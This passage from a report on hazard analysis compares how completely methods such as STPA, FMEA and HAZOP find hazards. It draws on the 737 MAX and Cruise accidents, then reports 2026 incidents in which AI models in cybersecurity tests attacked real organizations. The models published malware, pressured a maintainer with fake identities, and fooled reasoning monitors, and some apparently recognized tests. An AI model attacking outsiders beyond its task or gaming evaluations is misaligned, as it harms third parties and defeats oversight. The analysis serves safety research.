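The hazard-driven criterion limits failures only in the scenarios on the list. In the earlier example, 12,000 trials limited failures in the hospital's 20 scenarios to one in 50,000 orders. If no safeguard catches it, a single unlisted scenario that arises in one out of 10,000 orders would cause five times as many failures. So the number of hazards that analysts usually miss matters a great deal.

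It is hard to measure how many hazards analysts miss because nobody has a complete list to compare theirs with. Researchers have used substitutes, such as the combined findings of several analysts or the causes of past accidents.

### Suokas's three measures

Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, distinguished three ways to evaluate a hazard analysis. Reliability is the agreement between analysts who study the same system independently. Coverage compares one method's findings with those of other methods. Validity compares a method's findings with the causes of real accidents.

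The hospital could measure all three by having two teams apply STPA to the assistant separately, comparing their lists (reliability), and checking those lists against fault trees (coverage) and the hospital's records of medication errors (validity). An analysis can do well on reliability and coverage but badly on validity. For example, if both teams work from a description that doesn't mention the pharmacy's suppliers, they may agree perfectly and both omit the double-strength syrup.

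Suokas evaluated HAZOP and a method called work safety analysis. Both produced a lot of information useful for preventing accidents but had obvious gaps. He attributed many of the omissions to the search procedures, which work more like rules of thumb than algorithms. A guide word such as "late" prompts analysts to think about delays, but they have to come up with the specific delays themselves.

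Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, tested the methods against 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. The four methods included HAZOP and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts consider how each component could fail and trace the effects upwards. Suokas and Pyy judged whether an analysis of the whole plant with the methods would have identified each cause of each incident.

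They concluded that the methods would have found 55% of the causes overall. The figure was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

These figures are judgments of what analyses would have found if someone had carried them out. Suokas and Pyy knew what had gone wrong, and hindsight makes a cause look easier to find, so 55% may be too high. But it could also be too low, because plants tend to fix the problems they foresee, which probably leaves obscure causes overrepresented in the incidents that still happen. The differences between the categories are more informative than the overall figure. They suggest that analysts could miss two of the hospital's hazards, because a change of supplier is a management decision and a nurse who misreads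 "dose checked" has misdiagnosed the state of the process.

### Three methods and 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, divided into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, antilock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of other aircraft.

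The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. Each group then combined its members' findings into one list of safety requirements for the software. A requirement might be that the train's doors stay closed while it is moving.

| Average per list | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 40% | 63.3% | 70% |
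| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The first row, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", compares the lengths of the methods' lists of requirements, so it does not show that STPA missed 55.7% of them. The three figures add up to exactly 100%. If the total counted each requirement once, any requirement found by two methods would push the sum above 100%. Either no two methods produced the same requirement, which is very unlikely, or the total counts duplicates separately. In that case, if all three methods found every requirement, each would score only 33.3%.

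The second row is closer to one. It groups the requirements into types, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs. Even STPA missed 30% of the types that the three methods found between them. The classification comes partly from a book by Leveson, who developed STPA, so it may favor that method.

The experiment also had a small sample, since the 21 students worked in groups and produced only nine lists, three per method. The STPA groups took longer to write their lists and produced only about 10% more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups. They used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with extra time. Few of the students had studied safety analysis before, and professionals might have done better with any of the methods.

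### Two analysts and one collision-avoidance system

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes two analyses of a system that warns drivers of a collision ahead and brakes if they do not respond. One researcher had already analyzed the system with STPA. A second, who had not seen the results, analyzed it with FMEA from the same documents. The two estimated that they spent about the same amount of time.

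STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. Sulaman and colleagues say that 13 were on both lists, but in their table, only 11 of STPA's hazards match any of FMEA's. The counts differ, apparently because two of STPA's hazards are broad and each matches two narrower ones from FMEA. At STPA's level of detail, there were 30 different hazards, of which 11 were on both lists, 11 only on STPA's and eight only on FMEA's.

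STPA therefore missed 27% of the combined list, and FMEA missed 37%. If all 30 hazards are real, the true miss rates are at least that high, because the combined list leaves out any hazard both researchers missed.

Some of the omissions were serious. Unnecessary automatic braking, which could cause a crash from behind, was on the STPA list but not the FMEA list. The STPA list left out a hazard that tied for the highest risk score in the FMEA, that the driver's own brakes might fail to engage when automatic braking hands over to them. The researcher who used STPA rated seven of the 11 hazards found only with that method as catastrophic, about the same proportion as on the full STPA list.

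The result counts against Leveson and Thomas's claim that, in every comparison so far, STPA has found everything the older methods found. Sulaman and colleagues note that people involved in developing STPA ran earlier comparisons of it with methods such as FMEA. However, the result comes from one application by one researcher, and a more experienced analyst might have found the missing eight with STPA.

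The design can't separate the effects of the methods from those of the people who used them. The researcher who applied FMEA had 20 years of experience in industry, while the one who applied STPA had about five years in research. Two people using the same method might have produced lists that differed just as much. To find out, Sulaman and colleagues would have needed a second analyst for each method, as Suokas's measure of reliability requires.

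Neither list contained a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but it depends on a driver noticing a warning and reacting to it. Pressing the brake during automatic braking also deactivates the system for that collision, so a driver who pressed too gently might slow the car less than the system would have. Both methods share this omission, so it counts against neither in the comparison.

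### Exceptional events in use cases

Two larger experiments, with 18 students and 82 professionals, measured how well individuals find exceptional events in use cases. A use case describes step by step how someone uses software, such as an online bookshop. An exceptional event might be an expired credit card or an out-of-stock book. These events are not safety hazards, but the task resembles the hospital's because participants had to imagine what could go wrong at each step.

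Participants worked alone for an hour on a specification with 33 use cases. Half of each group searched however they liked, and the other half used HAZOP's guide words. The reference list combined the valid events that participants in both experiments proposed. The analysis excluded 18 of the professionals, mostly because they were interrupted or spent time on a different task.

| Average share of events found | Own approach | HAZOP guide words |
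|---|---|---|
| Students | 17% | 26% |
| Professionals | 15% | 19% |

The guide words helped, but even the best group missed about three quarters of the events in the steps it reviewed. The students did better than the professionals, perhaps because they had recently taken courses on use cases.

Students were more thorough with the guide words but also slower. They reviewed 0.64 steps a minute, compared with 2.23 using their own approach. If events were spread evenly over the steps, students without guide words found more than twice as many per minute. Guide words therefore suit a team that wants a complete list and can allow more time, but a team with only one hour might do better without them.

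### Completeness against a pooled list

The miss rate depends on how many people contributed to the reference list, so rates of 27% in one study and 85% in another don't mean that the second group of analysts was three times worse. If two lists are combined, the average list must contain at least half of the hazards on the combined list, however poor both are. With 80 lists, the minimum is just over 1%. Adding a participant who thinks of a new hazard raises everyone else's miss rate, even though their lists are the same.

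| | Who made each list | Reference | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | Seven students | Types of requirement found by three methods | 40% to 70% |
| Sulaman and colleagues | One researcher | Hazards from two lists | 63% and 73% |
| Use-case experiments | One student or professional | Events from more than 80 people | 15% to 26% |
| Suokas and Pyy | Nobody (the researchers judged what the methods would find) | Causes of 69 incidents | 55% |

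In the first three rows, a hazard that nobody thought of is missing from both the list and the reference, so it isn't counted as a miss. Those miss rates are therefore too low, provided that the reference entries are valid, which some may not be. In the use-case experiments, participants proposed 4,024 events, and the researchers rejected 1,593 as invalid or impossible for the software to detect. Keeping all of these in the reference would have inflated the miss rates.

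The incidents Suokas and Pyy used are a better reference in one respect, because they can include causes that no analyst had thought of. But incidents show only what has already gone wrong, and the hospital's assistant is too new to have had many.

In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981), at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, set the more modest goal that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not yet investigated. Ladkin's idea of relative completeness, which came more than two decades later, is similar. Taylor then examined how complete a risk analysis procedure was in practice while a chemical plant was being built and operated.

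Unlike comparing lists on paper, following a plant through construction and operation can reveal hazards that were not in the drawings. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, similarly repeated their analysis at several stages of a unit's design and construction. The hospital could likewise analyze the assistant on paper, again when it drafts orders that nobody uses, and a third time after nurses start to rely on it. If a later analysis is the first to find a hazard that was already present at an earlier stage, the earlier analysis missed it.

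### The electric-power industry's comparison

The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) compared hazard analysis methods because nuclear plants were replacing analog controls with digital ones. Utility engineers had told EPRI that traditional methods didn't work as well on digital equipment as the engineers wanted, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's meeting transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

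According to *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*, by Turner, Wheeler and colleagues, EPRI evaluated five methods for comprehensiveness, practicality and cost-effectiveness: FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and purpose graphs. Purpose graphs are diagrams that relate a system's measurements and processes to its states and goals.

Turner and colleagues then considered how well each method would work for cybersecurity. FMEA examines single failures and does not deal with complex interactions or timing. HAZOP does not analyze the combined effects of several failures. STPA handles interactions well, but it isn't meant to explain how a component fails, and examining every control action in a complex system is tedious.

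EPRI's researchers told a committee that advises the US nuclear regulator that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (2015). This judgment about what each method can and can't represent explains why the methods produce different lists of hazards, but it doesn't measure how many hazards each one misses.

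Combining methods can also save work. At the 2013 meeting, EPRI's Ray Torok suggested that analysts first use a method that works down from unwanted events, then apply FMEA only to the components that matter. He guessed that this might shorten a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages.

EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories later developed a method that adds STPA's unsafe control actions to fault trees. In *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, Williams and Clark tried it on a laboratory rig that pumps water into a cooling tank. The ordinary fault tree for the tank draining had seven basic events, and the combined tree had 30.

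According to the ordinary tree, two things had to go wrong, such as the pump stopping and a valve sticking open. The combined tree showed that either of two digital components could cause both failures by itself. The wrong weight in the hospital's fault tree likewise defeats two layers of protection at once.

*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) analyzed a simplified version of a nuclear plant's feedwater system. An ordinary fault tree produced 36 minimal combinations of failures, and the combined fault tree produced 256, including all 36 from the ordinary one.

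That increase exaggerates how much the ordinary tree missed, because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of basic events. If a tank drains only when both a pump and a valve fail, and each can fail in two ways, there are four combinations. With four ways each, there are 16. On the laboratory rig, the number of basic events rose about fourfold, while the number of combinations rose from 12 to 176, nearly fifteenfold.

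Both examples also began with a known hazard, and the analysts looked for more ways it could happen. The examples show that combining methods finds missing causes, but they provide little evidence about missing hazards such as the Garcia error. The full EPRI (2022) method relies on STPA to identify both hazards and their causes, so analysts may never build a fault tree for a hazard that STPA misses.

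### Hazard analysis with language models

Engineers tried to automate hazard analysis long before language models existed. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and concludes that attempts to partly automate HAZOP have not been fully satisfactory. Language models can now write many plausible scenarios, as they did for *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*.

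A long list of candidate hazards doesn't show whether the models added new ones or repeated ones any analyst would list. Grouping the scenarios into common types, as that paper did, makes the list readable, but it could hide an unusual scenario that appeared only once, which is the kind a hospital most needs from a second opinion.

To test whether a model helps, the hospital could have its analysts finish their list before they see the model's. Pharmacists would then discard invalid entries and merge duplicates without knowing where each entry came from. The model's contribution is the number of valid hazards that only it found. The model would have been well worth using if it had proposed only ten hazards but one was the Garcia error, and would have wasted the pharmacists' time if it had proposed 200 and none were both valid and new.

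Ten runs of the same model are less independent than ten analysts because they share the same training and the same description of the hospital. They may all omit the same hazards, so their agreement is weak evidence that the list is complete.

### Whether to combine methods or perfect one

The experiments suggest that combining methods helps more than refining one, although none compared the two approaches directly. In the use-case experiments, guide words raised the share of events found by nine percentage points for students and four for professionals. In the collision-avoidance study, FMEA added eight hazards to the 22 found by STPA, an increase of 36%. However, the second analysis roughly doubled the work, and some of the gain may have come from adding a second person.

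The use-case results suggest that the events found depend a great deal on who does the analysis. If everyone within each of the four groups had found the same events, the four averages would add up to roughly 100% or more, because the reference list contained only events that at least one group had found. They add up to 77%, so people with similar backgrounds who used the same approach must have found different events. A hospital that can afford two analyses should use different people as well as different methods.

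STPA missed eight of the 30 hazards in the collision-avoidance study, even though it is a system approach, the only kind that Cameron and colleagues argue can provide completeness. Better guide words and training are worth having, but these experiments give no evidence that these improvements would bring any single method close to a complete list.

Combining methods has limits too, because people who work from the same documents can miss the same hazards. Suokas and Pyy recommend adding detailed analyses of important human activities and collecting operating experience. For the hospital, this could mean watching nurses approve orders on a night shift, or asking the pharmacy what changed in the past year. Asking the pharmacy might well reveal the double-strength syrup, which rereading the software's design documents would not.

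The time for a second team to look for hazards could come from testing. Halving the accepted failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would require about 12,000 more trials, or 200 hours of a pharmacist's time, and would lower the number of allowed failures by one per 100,000 orders. If the second team used those 200 hours and found one unprotected scenario that arises in one order out of 10,000, fixing it would prevent up to ten times as many failures.

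## Accidents and incidents that testing did not prevent

An accident can reveal a hazard that every analyst missed, which comparing their lists cannot do. Investigators sometimes also establish what the developers had listed and tested beforehand. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, and a series of tests in which AI models attacked real computer systems all involved systems that had passed earlier checks. In each case, the developers may have missed a hazard, missed a cause, or used a test that did not represent the scenario it was meant to cover.

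### How Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after takeoff, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should have done nothing.

Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the reading from just one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was too high during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

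Boeing's list of hazards included MCAS activating without a valid reason and moving the stabilizer as far as the software allowed, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which the US National Transportation Safety Board issued in September 2019. Boeing rated this hazard "major", above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating meant that the event should be rare and might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload.

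It depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognize the unwanted movement and immediately counter it, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes setting two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and guidance from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed them.

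A hazard's rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, so it had to do less to protect them if they didn't. It revised MCAS in March 2016 and had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a simulator, but the rating stayed the same.

### Simulator tests without the other alerts

To test the hazard, Boeing moved the stabilizer in an engineering simulator at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. It told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded regardless of the cause, so it did not simulate a faulty angle sensor. On the real aircraft, however, a false angle reading also set off other alerts.

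| What the pilots faced | Simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Nose moving down, trim wheel turning, heavier controls | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker (the control column vibrates to warn of a stall) | No | Yes |
| Alerts that the two airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alerts that the two altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

The NTSB found that the crews' responses differed and did not match Boeing's assumptions. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the crash. That crew countered several nose-down movements before using the cutout switches, turned the power back on, saw the problem return, and cut it off again. The crew on the crash flight countered more than 20 movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to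 keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the power was back on shortly before impact, when MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had listed the hazard and tested it, so the main failure was that the test was unrepresentative. If the testers had started with a false angle reading and reproduced all its effects, the pilots would have had to deal with the alerts too. This is a good reason for the hazard-driven criterion to require trials of each causal scenario instead of each hazard. In the hospital, testers might show a nurse an overdose on a screen with no other warnings. If the wrong weight that causes the overdose also triggers warnings about three other drugs, even 600 trials without those warnings will not show how often nurses catch the error in practice.

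The way Boeing divided up its safety analysis may have contributed. The FAA commissioned a review by a panel from its own staff, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities. The panel's report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function", as Reuters reported. The panel also criticized the lack of a unified, top-down evaluation. Even a thorough assessment of the stabilizer can omit alerts that other systems produce.

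The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure if their safety assessment assumes that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing such assumptions. The FAA had already ordered a change to the flight manual after the first crash. The new text described the effects of a false angle reading and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. It was in force when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. The change gave pilots more information about the cause, but the mitigation still depended on their response.

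### A robotaxi that moved after a collision

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose January 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and therefore tried to pull over. In a recall notice filed with the US road-safety regulator in November 2023, Cruise traced the defect to its collision-detection software, which could make the car pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed where it was.

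Cruise had therefore analyzed what its cars should do after a collision, at least enough to design different responses. Pulling over was itself a mitigation, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But having two responses does not show that Cruise had considered a person trapped under the car, or had tested the software with a dummy in that position. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, criticizes the software for failing to keep track of the pedestrian and for moving the car too readily after a crash.

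The accident fits best as a missing cause, because the detector got the person's position wrong, which made a protective maneuver dangerous. But the label depends on how broadly the list describes its hazards. If the hazard is listed as "the car injures a pedestrian", it was on the list and this cause was missing. If "the car moves with someone underneath" counts as a separate hazard, that entry may have been missing altogether. If Cruise tested collisions with pedestrians, but only ones that left them in front of the car, the tests were also unrepresentative.

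Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles without a fix. At those rates, a test fleet would need to drive about 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering at least one. A tester who had thought of the situation could recreate it in a day with a dummy on a closed track.

### Tests in which AI models attacked outsiders

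In 2026, the tests themselves created a hazard. AI companies and government institutes measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, partly to decide on safeguards. They often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

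In four runs, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems then ran. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

On July 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered similar behavior in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.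 A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's mistake was different from the other organization's. It relied on the test machines being isolated, which nobody had adequately checked, and so missed a cause of the incident, the misconfigured connection. The hazard-driven criterion allows an inspection to replace trials when a design makes a scenario impossible, but someone still has to do the inspection. Here that could have meant trying to reach an outside website from each test machine. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of every route to the internet, or monitoring during the runs, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also writes that an exercise with only fictional targets can appear low-risk, which may explain why the checks were weaker than they should have been.

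AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that models could download tools. It had accepted the risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It did not anticipate that a model would use the connection to target real people, so this is the closest of the cases to a missing hazard. The case also illustrates Leveson's advice to monitor the assumptions behind a safety analysis, since a more capable model could do much more with the same connection.

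### What the models' own safety tests had missed

Isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but the company's tests should also have revealed that the models might attack outsiders. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task despite the danger of causing harm.

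Neither problem was new. Anthropic had previously reported that one model rationalized price-fixing in a business exercise and that another searched for users' login details. It therefore knew about the hazard of reckless behavior, but its tests had never included this causal scenario, a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no intended solution within its scope.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said the models arguably had good reason to believe that everything they reached was simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. The difference affects the choice of mitigation, because correct information should stop the attacks if a false belief caused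 them.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's most serious incident without an internet connection. A long exercise produces more text than a model can keep in view, so the software periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers added between zero and 16 statements to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

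With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. If that instruction were the mitigation, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence would be about 28%. An instruction in the original prompt might work better, since a model would normally find the limits of its task there.

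Testing Mythos 5 only by asking whether the attack was acceptable would therefore have given a misleadingly good result. Like Boeing's simulator tests, such a test would have left out the conditions that made the correct response difficult. Five of the other six models in the comparison also frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people.

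The same reasoning could defeat a second layer of protection. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and look for dangerous behavior. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The hospital's fault tree has the same weakness, since a wrong weight defeats both the assistant and the dose check. Monitors that watch for dangerous actions and block them as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

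### Tests added after the incidents

To find out whether the behavior was widespread, Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 varied scenarios in a simulated environment. Each gave the model a legitimate target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no such attempt in five runs would be about 1%. A few trials would therefore have been enough to reveal the problem, and adding this scenario to the earlier tests would have helped far more than increasing their sample size.

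| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's newest models had low rates, but they also suspected that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead be too high, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated and might attack less often if it thought they were real.

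An AI model can behave differently when it detects that a situation is artificial, whereas an aircraft's stabilizer does not move differently because it is being tested. A team can therefore add the right scenario to the hazard list, run hundreds of trials, and still have unrepresentative tests. The confidence limits then apply only to the model's behavior in tests it can detect.

### Warnings published before the 2026 incidents

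Several earlier publications had described parts of this hazard. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model reported a capture-the-flag exercise in which the intended target failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing equipment and used it to get the flag. It did not attack an outside organization, but it persisted when the exercise was broken and used a route that had been left open.

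AISI had already released tools for isolating AI agents in August 2025 and a benchmark of agents' ability to break out of isolation in March 2026. On July 21, 2026, four days before the unsanctioned actions began, it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In the July incident, the models reached the internet through a route AISI had given them, without breaking out of their isolated machines.

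The general danger was therefore known, but these publications did not describe a test that would lead a model to attack uninvolved people. An analyst could have identified this possibility by considering the known behaviors together with an open connection. AISI (2026) concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Such environments would also protect against motives and methods that nobody has listed.

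### Hindsight and missing accident reports

Hindsight can make these connections look more obvious than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events ended. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely than the others did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. Accident investigators face the same difficulty. Once a robotaxi has dragged someone, "a person is under the car" looks like an obvious entry for a hazard list, but beforehand it would have been one possibility among thousands.

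Documents written before an accident are better evidence that people could have foreseen it. For the 737 MAX, the NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and the aviation industry, which found no available methods for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. It also cites a 2009 Air France crash, after which French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem. Pilots' difficulty with multiple alerts was therefore on record years before the MAX crashes. But even this evidence is somewhat biased, because investigators look for warnings that came true and have little reason to count the ones that didn't.

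Accidents are also a biased sample of hazards. Suppose the hospital has 21 dangerous scenarios, lists 20 of them and prevents all 20. Every accident will come from the one it missed. Someone who reads only the accident reports will conclude that the hazard list failed every time, although it covered 95% of the scenarios. The overdoses that the dose check stopped will not appear in those reports, so accidents can't show what share of hazards an analysis usually finds. They also can't show that another way of choosing tests would have done better, unless someone applies both methods to the same system.

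The 2026 incidents avoid part of this problem because the organizations kept records of runs in which nothing went wrong, but the rates still need careful interpretation. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. The review missed a set of runs with internet access, in which Anthropic later found the fourth incident. The rate is also a poor measure of how the models behave when they reach a real system, because the total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which the dangerous situation arose, as with the telecom agent, which broke a rule in 94% of the cases where the rule applied.

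Some incidents may never be recorded. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. By the time Anthropic published, it had made contact with two of the three organizations that Claude had attacked, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

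## Hazard analyses and surveys of frontier AI

Several of the 2026 incidents came from scenarios that nobody had listed or tested in time. By then, researchers had begun to apply hazard analysis to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Others have surveyed which risks public benchmarks and company policies cover. Little of this work uses a list of hazards to decide when to stop testing.

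### STPA on an internal research agent

Simon Mylius wrote *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper concerns an agent that runs experiments for an AI company's researchers, reads and changes the company's code, and browses the web. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. Mylius took this setup from a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

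He lists six losses to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the ability to operate. He notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as harm to national security. He examines the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders.

| Step | Identified | Pursued further |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 6 | 1 |
| Hazards | 18 (4 shown) | 1 |
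| Control actions | At least 24, by their numbering | 4 |
| Unsafe control actions | Several for each control action | 4 |
| Loss scenarios | 4 worked out | None tested |

Mylius assumed that the company had already identified the 18 hazards through threat modeling. His demonstration shows how STPA finds causes of a known hazard, but it can't show whether STPA would have found the hazards themselves.

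The control structure contains 14 people, teams, models and pieces of software, including a human auditor and a weaker model that monitors the agent. Mylius asked STPA's four questions about each control action, then chose four unsafe control actions to illustrate different types of cause. In one scenario, the team responsible for safeguards detects an attempt to send data out but delays shutting the agent down because the company wants to finish an important project. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and the team believes closer monitoring will be enough. In another, a bug prevents the agent's memory from resetting between tasks, and nobody notices because nothing checks that the reset worked. The other two scenarios involve a mistaken audit and the agent's use of stored files.

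Mylius links the late shutdown to 12 of the 18 hazards, and each of the other three unsafe actions to 10 or 12. This overlap would reduce the number of trials needed to satisfy the hazard-driven criterion, since one set of shutdown trials could count toward 12 hazards. It also means that a single weak safeguard leaves most of the hazards poorly controlled.

Mylius claims that STPA can be used to check the coverage of an existing safety case, because his analysis identified causes that the sketch had not addressed. The claim is plausible, but this comparison is a weak test of it. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius doesn't count the additional causes. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found them. He recommends a better test, in which one or two people at an AI company apply STPA to a single threat and compare the results with those of the company's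 current methods.

Mylius also read the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. They mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but none describes a systematic method for identifying hazards. A company could be using one without publishing it, so he asks developers to name their method.

### Turning loss scenarios into tests

Mylius outlines how a company could build a safety case from STPA. The main claim, that the system is safe to deploy, splits into claims about losses, then hazards, control actions, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. Each branch ends with evidence that a mitigation is in place. The outline has no criterion for how much evidence is enough.

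The memory bug would be easy to test. A tester could store a random number in the agent's memory, order a reset and check whether the number is still there. A computer could automate this, and 3,000 resets without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

The late shutdown is much harder because it depends on people. The company could stage an alarm and time the response, but after ten successful drills the upper limit on the failure rate would still be 26%. The drills would also be unrepresentative if staff suspected an exercise or if no important project was at stake. The company would do better to change the design, for example by letting security staff shut the agent down without anyone's consent. An inspector could then confirm that the staff have this power, although only drills could show how readily they use it.

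### Three other analyses

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines whether STPA needs changes to work on AI. It applies STPA to a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an insulin-dosing system that learns by trial and error, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Of these, only the image generators resemble frontier AI.

Rismani's information on the sepsis model came from one meeting with its developers and a published paper. For the insulin system, she met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Differences between the three analyses may therefore come from the amount of information she had as well as the type of AI.

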